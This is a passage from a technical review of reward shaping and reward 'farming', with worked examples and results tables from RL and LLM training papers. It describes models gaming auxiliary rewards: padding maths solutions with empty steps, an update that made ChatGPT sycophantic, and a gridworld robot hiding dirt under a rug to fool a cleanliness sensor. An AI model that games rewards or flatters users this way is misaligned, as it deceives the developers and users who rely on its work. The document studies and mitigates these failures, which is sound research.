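One of their tests had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and $\Phi$ was the number of levers the agent had tried. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pulling a new lever always earned 0.9 more in auxiliary reward than pulling an old one. Once the agent had tried them all, every pull earned the same auxiliary reward, $-10$. Agents tried more levers than they did without the bonus and still settled on the right one. When the researchers instead rewarded variety in the last ten pulls, agents kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

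Mountain Car gave a similar result. Agents with a plain bonus for distance from the valley floor learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the car's current distance as an ordinary potential was safe but didn't help, while using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far helped agents reach the goal sooner.

Lidayan and colleagues suggest handling the noisy television by testing the prediction model on a fixed set of examples and using its best accuracy so far as the potential. Watching random pictures can't keep raising that accuracy. A designer still has to find a suitable measure of knowledge for each task, and their experiments used much smaller tasks than Montezuma's Revenge.

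### Can a bonus encourage exploration if the agent repays it?

An agent that fully understood that the bonus is later subtracted would ignore it. Forbes and colleagues accept this and rely on the agent not learning it too soon. They subtract the bonus at the end of the episode, deliberately lengthening the reward horizon, which shaping usually shortens. The delay makes the connection harder to learn, so the bonus can guide the agent in the meantime.

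This worked in the key-and-door grid. At the setting in the table, agents without a bonus never learned the task, while agents that repaid each bonus ten steps later learned it faster than agents that kept their bonuses. In an easier version with $\gamma = 0.99$, agents needed 1.5 million steps to converge with the plain bonus, 1.7 million using PBIM with the average subtracted, and 3 million without a bonus. Forbes and colleagues think PBIM may have been slower than the plain bonus because agents learned to ignore the repaid bonus before they had solved the task.

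Results on Montezuma's Revenge give the objection more support. PBIM's failure there doesn't count as evidence, because huge penalties stopped those agents before motivation could matter. But GRM with a delay of 1 avoids the huge penalties and still did worse than the plain bonus, as expected if agents quickly learned that the bonus was worthless. The agents whose bonus faded to zero also lost much of their score, so they may have needed it throughout training. However, removing a reward also changes what the agent has to learn, and that alone could have lowered their scores. A test that varied the delay before the bonus is subtracted, while keeping each subtraction small, would better separate these explanations.

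## Does it happen when language models are trained?

Language models rewarded for each good step of reasoning have padded their solutions with needless steps, until they solved fewer problems than before training. Researchers have since found ways to combine step scores without rewarding padding. Some of these borrow from potential-based shaping, but the versions used in training lack its full guarantee. OpenAI has also described two cases in ChatGPT where an added reward encouraged unwanted behaviour, although it didn't measure how much worse the models did their task as a result.

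### Text as a sequence of states

Suppose a developer trains a language model to solve maths problems. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds more text. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but developers often treat a whole line of reasoning as one step. The episode ends when the model stops writing. A program checks the final answer, and the model earns the task reward if it matches the known one. Because this reward comes only at the end, developers may add auxiliary rewards for good steps, the right format, a suitable length, useful tool calls or a particular style. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step.

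A language model's text only grows, so the model can't return to an earlier state, and there are no positive cycles in the strict sense. But the model can nearly always write another step. If every step has a positive score, the model can collect more reward by writing more steps, much as an agent can by waiting beside the goal to collect a bonus.

A model can build up a given text in only one way, so the total score so far depends only on the text and can serve as a potential. Without discounting, each step's score is then exactly the change in potential. The guarantee fails because this potential isn't 0 when the solution ends, so the model keeps the whole total, just as the delivery robot kept the potential of the front desk.

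### Padding a solution

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and a process reward model added up to 1 more for each step. Training also penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

The process reward model was trained on automatic labels. For each step in a sample solution, another model tried eight times to finish the solution from that point. The step was labeled correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A needless step can easily pass this test because it doesn't stop the other model from finishing.

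The trained model wrote more and more steps. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.9. It then continued with steps containing a single word or an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Even at 0.12 each, 42 of these steps earn more than a correct answer. The return was 146.42.

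Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Write $r_k$ for the score of step $k$ in a solution of $K$ steps. The Clip method subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

$$F_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\,0).$$

Good steps now earn nothing, and poor ones lose reward. The Delta method subtracts the next step's score from each score:

$$F_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1,\\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1,\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K.\end{cases}$$

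Each step's auxiliary reward is its score minus the next step's score, which resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. Most terms cancel, so the auxiliary rewards for a whole solution add up to $r_1$, the score of its first step.

The training algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step on. Under Delta, that total is the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer, so padding no longer increases the credit for earlier steps. However, a step's own score can still outweigh a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 5. If one opening step scores 0.95 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, its average credit is $0.95 + 3 = 3.95$. If another scores 0.5 and leads to a correct answer 65% of the time, its average credit is $0.5 + 3.25 = 3.75$. The model therefore learns to prefer the first opening, even though it leads to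 fewer correct answers.

The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems. In the first column of results, each token was the model's most likely next token, and in the second, each was sampled at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Training reward | Most likely token | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
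| Final answer + step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Final answer + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Final answer + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Final answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The figures for plain step scores come from the first of five passes through the training problems, because accuracy fell further after that. The repairs prevented the collapse, but step scores then added little to what the model learned from final answers alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding Clip and Delta changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the models chose the most likely token. The gains were somewhat larger, up to 1.8 points, when the models sampled tokens at random. Gao and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so chance could explain some of these differences.

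They also tested a model that scores a whole solution by how likely its answer is to be correct. Adding this score made almost no difference, probably because the training program could already check the answer.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that models exploit step scores because the scores are added up. In one example, a model wrote three lines of planning, which scored highest, and then six lines of working, some of them wrong. Training on the summed scores made planning more likely and the incorrect working less likely, which taught the model to plan without solving the problem.

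Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. If $w$ is the position of that step, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_K) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share its score because they led to it, and later steps get nothing. In practice, the program multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

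$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i.$$

With $T = 0.5$, scores of 1, −1 and 1 become about 0.02, −0.96 and 0.02. The training algorithm can then add up the new scores as usual, and as $T$ approaches zero the totals approach those given by the formula for $G_t$.

The table compares the methods on a four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95. It shows the total auxiliary reward for the original solution and for two padded versions, one with ten added empty steps scoring 0.2 each and the other with ten added copies of the last step scoring 0.95 each. Clip's threshold is 0.8.

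| Method | Original | Ten empty steps added | Ten copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.7 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Average | 0.925 | 0.407 | 0.943 |
| Clip | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Worst step | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Averaging the rewards across steps stops empty steps from raising the score, but repeating a good step can still raise it. Gao and colleagues found the same when they tested artificially padded solutions, where averaging could give a higher score to a solution that repeated its last sentence many times. Subtracting a penalty for each step failed on all three kinds of padding they tried.

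Cheng and colleagues trained three models on maths problems. When they rewarded a solution with the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at the beginning. When they used the score of the worst step instead, models did about as well as those that learned from checked answers and took about 30% as many training steps. The best model also learned from checked answers for 10% of the problems. It solved 82.5% of the AMC23 competition problems and averaged 53.3% over five sets of problems.

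The runs that used only step scores replaced the task reward instead of shaping it. The mixed run is closer to shaping, but scoring a solution by its worst step still isn't guaranteed to keep the best policy, because a wrong solution's worst step can score higher than a right solution's.

When a solution is scored by its worst step, adding steps can never raise the score. This removes any reward for padding but somewhat favors very short solutions. Cheng and colleagues saw models reduce their solutions to one step or none, and they changed how the program compares solutions to prevent one of these exploits.

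They also report that training could collapse within five updates when the model produced long, repetitive text that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker marked this text correct, so the fault was in the task reward.

### Checking 84,000 solutions

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) takes the group's corrections for exploration bonuses and adapts them to step scores. It tests them on an existing dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning is labelled 1 for good or −1 for poor, and each solution is marked right or wrong.

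For each question, they found which solutions had the highest total reward, counting both the line labels and the final answer. If the auxiliary reward leaves the best policy unchanged, all the correct solutions, and only those, should tie for the highest total. The table shows the percentage of all solutions in each group.

| Reward | Right, in first place | Right, not first | Wrong, in first place | Wrong, not first |
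|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original line scores | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| Mean subtracted | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| Adapted ADOPS | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |

With the original scores, 30% of the top-ranked solutions were wrong. The 44.8% in the next column is less worrying than its size suggests, because many of those correct solutions may have lost only to another correct solution with more good lines. A model that preferred the longer one would still solve the problem.

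Delta appears to put more wrong solutions first than the original scores do, but it probably didn't rank most of them above a right one. Delta leaves only the first line's score in the total. If a right answer is worth 1, a right solution with a good first line totals 2, while a wrong solution totals at most 1. A wrong solution can therefore come first only if no right solution to that question has a good first line. Since almost all the right solutions in the dataset came first, most of the 13.5% must belong to questions with no right solution in the dataset. Rewarding a wrong solution to such a question could still mislead a model.

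The zeros for the two corrected rewards follow from how Forbes and colleagues constructed those rewards, so they mainly confirm that the formulas work as intended. The researchers did not train a model on any of the rewards. Training searches for text that scores well, so it may find exploits that don't appear in solutions written beforehand.

### What guidance is left?

One of the corrections subtracts the solution's mean score $\bar F$ from the score of each line:

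$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F.$$

Subtracting the mean of 0.5 from scores of 1, 1, −1 and 1 gives 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 0. The adjusted scores have the same sum for every solution, so only the final answer affects the total. The method doesn't use discounting, so it avoids the enormous offsetting rewards that ruined training in Montezuma's Revenge.

Some training methods give every line of a solution the same credit, based on the solution's total score. With these methods, subtracting the mean from the line scores removes all the guidance they provide, because every attempt totals 0 until the model finds a right answer, as it would without shaping.

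Methods that credit each line with the rewards from that line on, as those of Gao and Cheng do, still get some guidance. In the example, the poor third line gets $-1.5 + 0.5 = -1$ and the good fourth line gets 0.5. But this kind of credit can also bring the original fault back. Suppose the first four lines of a solution each score 1, and the model can finish in one of two ways:

- Six more lines that each score 1 lead to a wrong answer. The mean is 1, so every corrected score is 0.
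- Six lines, three scoring 1 and three scoring −1, lead to a right answer worth 1. The mean is 0.4, so the corrected scores of these six lines total −2.4.

The solution with the right answer scores 1 over all its lines and the other scores 0, but counting only from the fifth line on, the right one scores −1.4 and the other still scores 0. The poor lines lowered the mean, which raised the corrected scores of the first four lines, and a method that ignores earlier rewards doesn't count that increase. The guarantee covers totals for whole solutions, so it doesn't rule out this reversal. A training run would show whether the reversal matters in practice.

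The adapted version of ADOPS leaves the model more guidance. It raises the total rewards of right solutions until they are equal, and reduces a wrong solution's total only if it would otherwise match or beat theirs. Two wrong solutions can therefore keep different totals, which may help a model that hasn't yet solved the problem. However, the model may also still earn some reward for padding wrong solutions, as long as their totals stay below those of right ones.

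### Paying for a change in the answer

A model that uses tools can also collect reward for using them needlessly. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, trained a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of a picture. During training, the program asks for the model's answer before the tool call and again after the model has considered the result. Each answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The auxiliary reward is the change:

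$$\Delta = r(a_2) - r(a_1),$$

where $a_1$ is the answer before the tool call and $a_2$ the answer after it. A crop that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2, and one that changes nothing earns 0.

Feng and colleagues compared this difference with the sum of the two scores. The model can exploit the sum by writing its answer early in its reasoning, so that both requests copy it. If the answer is right, the sum is 2 but the difference is 0. The model trained on the sum improved fastest at first but ended below a model with no reward for tool use. On five test sets, the model trained on the sum averaged 67.5%, compared with 72.0% for the full method. Over twelve test sets, the full method averaged 68.1%, and the best competing model of its kind averaged 63.7%.

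The model could still exploit the difference by giving a wrong answer first and correcting it after the tool call. This would earn 2, whereas being right from the start earns 0. Complete potential-based shaping would also penalize the model for going wrong in its early reasoning, but TACO rewards only the change across the tool call. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this. Its responses got shorter during training, which Feng and colleagues attribute to fewer unnecessary tool calls. The reward for the final answer also had a much larger weight, 1 against 0.15.

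TACO also has a format reward, which gives the model 0.5 for presenting its reasoning, code and answer in the required format. The model can earn it only once per response, and just as easily with a right answer as with a wrong one, so this reward gives the model no reason to pad its responses.

Feng and colleagues note that $\Delta$ has the form of potential-based shaping without discounting, but they don't claim the full guarantee. The program rescales $\Delta$ by comparing several attempts at the same question and applies it to a whole attempt instead of each step. It also ignores negative values of $\Delta$, leaving the reward for the final answer to penalise harmful tool calls.

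### Potentials from other attempts

Agents that act over many turns have a different problem with sparse rewards. If an agent does nine useful things and then fails, the training method may blame all ten actions equally. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, estimate potentials from a group of attempts at the same task. The potential $\Phi(s)$ is the average return of all visits to state $s$ in the group, and each action earns a credit based on

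$$\delta = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

with $\gamma = 1$ by default. Suppose an agent has to put a mug in a cabinet. Visits to the closed cabinet led to an average return of 0.4, and visits to the open cabinet to 0.6. Opening the cabinet then gives a $\delta$ of 0.2, even in an attempt that later fails.

The program compares $\delta$ with its values for other actions taken in the same state, and adds the result to a more conventional measure of credit. Zheng and colleagues state that this training signal lacks the policy invariance of potential-based shaping. But an agent can't accumulate credit by opening and closing the cabinet, because each action's potential-based credit depends only on its own $\delta$, not on the sum of later ones. The potentials also come from task returns, so a state gets a high potential only if some attempts that reached it went on to earn reward.

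They tested the method on simulated household tasks and online shopping. With the larger of two models, it succeeded in 96.5% of familiar household tasks, compared with 95.4% for the best competing method. On unfamiliar household tasks, it succeeded in 90.8%, compared with 92.2% for the best competitor. The shopping results, 79.1% against 78.5%, are too close to show which method is better, given the variation between evaluations.

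The weight of the potential-based credit also mattered. With the smaller model, adding it at full weight lowered success on familiar household tasks from 89.7% to 87.6%. Zheng and colleagues instead multiplied it by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate in the current group of attempts, so the credit has a quarter of its full weight when half the attempts succeed. With this change, success rose to 93.0%. The method also depends on recognising when two attempts reach the same state, which the program does by matching the text the agent sees. This matching would often fail if the wording varied.

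### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unwanted habit in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff and users noticed an even larger increase with GPT-5.4.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for playing it well. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

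During training, creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses that didn't use the Nerdy personality and couldn't earn its reward. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from responses with the personality to those without it, and that later training reinforced it because some of the examples came from the model's own outputs. The training data for GPT-5.5 also contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

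OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to discourage the habit in Codex, its coding tool.

This partly fits the definition of farming. The model received an extra reward for style and learned an easy way to raise it. But a goblin in a metaphor doesn't necessarily make an answer worse, and OpenAI doesn't report how well the model did its task with and without the reward. The Nerdy reward also seems to have been a poor measure of the style OpenAI wanted, which is a fault in the auxiliary reward. In responses without the personality, the model wasn't collecting the Nerdy reward, so farming can't directly explain the goblins there.

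### Rewarding what users like

A year earlier, an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had often found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users can also prefer agreeable answers.

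The company's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles giving an auxiliary reward too much weight relative to the task reward. An answer that agrees with the user may lose a little on the main reward but gain more from the ratings.

This case has the structure of farming more clearly than the goblin case does, because OpenAI added a second reward and the model got worse by the company's own standards. But the evidence that the second reward caused the decline is weaker. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI thought that each change may have contributed and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, but it published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. It's also debatable whether user approval was only a hint, since pleasing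 users is part of a chatbot's purpose. If OpenAI counted approval as part of the task, the fault was partly in how it defined the task reward.

Most of OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

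### Flattening a learned reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, study the other kind of "reward shaping", which rescales a single learned reward. They compare an answer's score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference answer and train on

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. A lead of 2 points raises the reward to 0.88 and a lead of 4 raises it to 0.98, so increasing the score further adds almost nothing. This is useful because the highest scores often come from a flaw the model has found in the scoring.

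Fu and colleagues tested the method on a model with 2 billion parameters. On one standard comparison of chatbot answers, its win rate was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing methods, and it still worked after two passes over the training data. But the formula still gives a higher reward to any answer with a higher score, even if the answer earned that score by exploiting a flaw. Fu and colleagues expect the model to exploit the score if training goes on long enough, so they recommend the method as a way to give developers more time to stop training.

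## How can farming be prevented or detected?

A designer who can't write a useful potential has several other options, such as giving each bonus only once or fading the bonuses out. Most of these options can stop an agent from looping or waiting for reward, but few help a learner that is already stuck. To detect farming, the designer has to measure task reward separately from auxiliary reward.

The table shows which of five problems each measure can fix: looping for reward, waiting beside the goal, quitting early to escape a penalty, taking detours past bonuses, and getting stuck on an early bonus when finishing would earn more. A "yes" means the measure can fix the problem if the designer sets it up correctly.

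| Measure | Looping | Waiting | Quitting early | Detours | Stuck learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each bonus once | Yes | Yes | If penalties have a cap | Partly | Sometimes |
| Fade the bonuses out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use a constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Pay only on success | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Learn the weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Get a potential from a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
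| Use no auxiliary reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |

### Paying each bonus once

Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor gets a reward of 1 only the first time it enters each cell. Stepping back and forth then earns nothing, so the best policy is to walk straight to the goal.

A designer can also cap penalties. In the earlier example, an agent crashed because the penalty of 1 per step made finishing worth −5 and crashing −4. If the designer stops subtracting once the penalties total 5, finishing is worth $-5 + 10 = 5$ and crashing is still worth −4. But the agent then has no incentive to hurry after its fifth step.

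As the detour example showed, one-off bonuses can still change the best policy, but a cap limits the damage. Suppose auxiliary rewards are never negative and their discounted total never exceeds $B$. Let $\pi$ be the best policy for $R + F$ and $\pi^*$ the best for $R$. Since $\pi$ earns at least as much shaped reward as $\pi^*$,

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi) \le J_F(\pi) - J_F(\pi^*) \le B.$$

The agent therefore loses at most $B$ in task return. If the goal is worth 9.1 after discounting and the cap is $B = 3$, the best policy must still reach the goal at least some of the time. If the goal is 100 steps away and worth only 3.7 after discounting, a cap of $B = 5$ could make ignoring the goal the best policy.

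Pleines and colleagues' Pokémon agents explored too much when the reward for new squares was too large, even though each square earned the reward only once per episode.

Giving each bonus only once also makes the reward depend on what happened earlier in the episode. The reward functions that Wang and colleagues tested can keep a record of bonuses already given. An agent that can't observe such a record may keep returning to places where it once earned a bonus.

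### Fading the bonuses out

A designer can multiply $F$ by a weight that falls to zero during training. The agent then finishes training on $R$ alone, so the policy that maximizes its reward is again the best policy for the task.

In the five-cell corridor at $\gamma = 0.99$, finishing becomes the best policy once the weight drops below 0.205. The looping agent is only a step from the goal by then, so it should soon discover this.

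Fading out the bonus may come too late in the longer corridor, because an agent that has settled in the starting cell almost never reaches the goal by chance. Without the bonus, nearly every episode returns zero, so a learner that changes its policy only when some episodes return more than others will stay in the starting cell.

A large penalty for collisions can teach a self-driving car that still drives badly never to move. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the driving improves, but they didn't test this.

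Fading out the auxiliary reward gave mixed results in other tests. It let Behboudian and colleagues' agents recover from bad advice in a small grid, but agents in Montezuma's Revenge lost much of their score as their exploration bonus faded.

### Turning the bonus into a constraint

Instead of adding hints to the task reward, the designer can require the agent to earn a certain amount of them and let it maximise task reward otherwise:

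$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_F(\pi) \ge b.$$

The usual method trains the agent on $R + \lambda F$, where $\lambda$ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda - \eta\,[J_F(\pi) - b]\big).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The weight rises if the agent earns less than the required amount from the hints and falls if it earns more. To limit an unwanted behaviour, the designer reverses the signs.

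In the five-cell corridor, walking to the goal earns about 3.94 in discounted hints, so suppose $b = 3.9$. The looping agent earns 51.2. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a starting weight of 1, the first update lowers $\lambda$ to about 0.53 and the second lowers it to about 0.05, which makes finishing the best policy. If the designer had set $b$ to 10, no direct walk could earn that much, and $\lambda$ would rise until the agent looped again. An agent that collects many hints without ever finding the goal also loses its guidance as $\lambda$ falls, as it would with fading.

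Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a robot in a 5-by-5 grid that could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. A sensor counted the cells that looked clean, and the robot learned from changes in that count. The robot never received a reward for delivering dirt, so the flaw was in the task reward itself rather than in a shaping reward added to it.

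Osei then subtracted 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Each final policy had one test episode:

| Agent | Final sensor reading | Dirt delivered, out of 4 | Dirt covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalties | 23 | 2 | 0 |

These penalties match the gap between the sensor's measure and the true one. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the floor has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's hands, so

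$$\text{rise in sensor reading} = \text{deliveries} + \text{covered or undelivered dirt}.$$

If a program allowed at most $K$ pieces of covered or undelivered dirt, deliveries could fall short of the rise in the sensor reading by at most $K$. Osei proved this but didn't train an agent under such a limit. The experiment instead used an ordinary penalty, with $\lambda$ fixed at 2.

The comparison also gives little evidence about the effect of the penalties alone. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of correct cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and performance then fell back toward that of the first agent. Osei says the final policy never abandons dirt, but the reported totals include one unit of cost with no covering, so the robot must have ended the episode carrying a piece.

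The EIPO method for exploration bonuses also uses a constraint.

### Paying only when the task succeeds

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to earn, and one model was getting almost all of it within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy dropped.

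Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a larger model's responses exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only for correct answers.

They also changed how training combines the two rewards. A common method called GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, then rescales the totals across several answers to the same question. If one of two answers earns nothing, the other gets a credit of about 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them, so an answer that earns both gets 1.41.

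The table gives results for the larger model on MATH and on AIME, a harder competition.

| Training | AIME correct | AIME too long | MATH correct | MATH too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GRPO, length rewarded if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
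| GDPO, length rewarded if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

Making the length reward conditional raised accuracy on AIME by 3 to 5 percentage points, but more responses ran over the limit. It didn't raise accuracy on MATH.

This rule doesn't always force the model to put correctness first, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. Suppose long answers are right 90% of the time and always exceed the limit, while short ones are right 40% of the time. With an unconditional length reward, short answers average $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$ and long ones 0.9. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, short answers average 0.8, so long ones score higher. But if short answers were right 50% of the time, they would average 1.0 and score higher than long ones despite being right less often.

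Auxiliary rewards given only on success also need a limit on their total. If the corridor's hints accumulate and the agent receives them all on reaching the goal, its best plan at $\gamma = 0.99$ is to go back and forth 36 times before finishing. A time penalty that applies only to successful episodes makes quitting early more attractive. In the crash example, crashing would total −3 instead of −4, while finishing would still total −5.

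The main drawback is that the agent gets no guidance before its first success, and shaping was meant to provide that guidance. The measure therefore works better for rewards that encourage secondary goals, such as brevity, than for rewards that hint at how to do the task.

### Learning the weight from the task reward

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let a program set a separate weight for the hint in each state and action. The agent trains on

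$$R(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,F(s,a),$$

where $z_\phi$ is the weight and $\phi$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine it. An inner level of training improves the policy for this sum. An outer level changes $\phi$ so that the resulting policy earns more task reward, using the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi J_R = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi(s,a)\; Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected task return after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The other factor describes how a change in the weights would change the policy, which is hard to calculate because the policy results from a whole training run. In one of their three approximations, Hu and colleagues consider only the latest policy update and calculate how slightly different weights would have changed it.

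In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. It lost 1 when the pole fell and earned an extra reward of 0.1, as a hint, for pushing in the direction of the lean. Hu and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated robots. They report that the methods used helpful hints, ignored unhelpful ones and sometimes made harmful ones useful. The weight on a hint can be negative, which can turn a reward for the wrong action into a penalty.

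The balancing agent gets task feedback whenever the pole falls. But if an agent has never received any task reward, $Q^\pi$ is zero everywhere and so is the gradient, so the outer level cannot learn. The method can correct a hint only after the agent has received some task reward.

The outer level also can't assign a single task return to a weight when several policies tie for the best shaped reward but earn different task returns. In the detour example, the direct route and the detour tie at a weight of about 0.64, but the direct route earns 1.7 more task reward. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore requires each setting to have either a unique best policy or best policies that all earn the same task return. According to Bahrpeyma, researchers don't yet know how quickly a reward can change without making the learner unstable.

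### Asking another model

Designers can ask a language model to write the auxiliary reward. Wang and colleagues did this for grid worlds in which an agent had to find keys and open doors. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting this reward and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

One method trains an agent briefly on each reward function and sends the results back to a language model, which can revise the function up to three times. The program warns of possible farming if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%.

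| Task | No shaping | First reward function | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8-by-8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Crossing lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

The gains in the first two rows don't show that the warnings worked, because the revision prompts also listed common mistakes in reward design, while the prompts for the first function didn't. When the researchers kept this list but removed the warnings, agents still succeeded 87.6% and 70.7% of the time on those two tasks. When they removed both, success fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. In another test, where the first prompt already contained the advice on reward design, revision made no statistically clear difference for any of three language models on either task.

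A safer option is to ask the model for a potential. Müller and Kudenko did this by having small vision language models compare pairs of images. On seven tasks, the models picked the image closer to the goal 47.7% to 75.3% of the time, while always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed.

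The researchers used these judgements both as a potential and as a direct reward added to the task reward. On two of five tasks, both methods helped by a similar amount. On the other three, the direct reward interfered with learning, while the potential sped it up. With artificial labels on a door-opening task, agents learned faster when at least 60% of the labels were right. Even when every label was wrong, agents started slowly but still learned the task.

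Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model split a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on each from 0 to 1. They use the score as a potential $\Phi(s,g)$, where $g$ is the current subgoal, and give the agent

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g).$$

They claim that this leaves the best policy unchanged however wrong the scores are. That is true while the subgoal stays the same, but the rewards don't cancel when it changes. Suppose picking up a key puts the agent in a state that scores 1 on that subgoal but only 0.2 on the next one, opening a door. The agent gains credit for a score of 1 on arrival but gives back only 0.2 on leaving, so it keeps a bonus of about 0.8 for completing the subgoal. To make the rewards cancel, the formula must use the new subgoal $g'$ in its first term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g')$.

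Hounwanou and colleagues checked their claim numerically in a three-state task and found the same best policy under all four potentials they tried. The subgoal never changed in that task, so the test couldn't reveal the problem.

Their pilot didn't test the shaping either. Scoring every step would have taken weeks on their computers, so they turned the shaping off and gave the agent only the subgoals. Over three runs, it succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary agent. It never advanced past its first subgoal because the language model's wording didn't match the phrases the program used to recognise completion.

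### Doing without shaping

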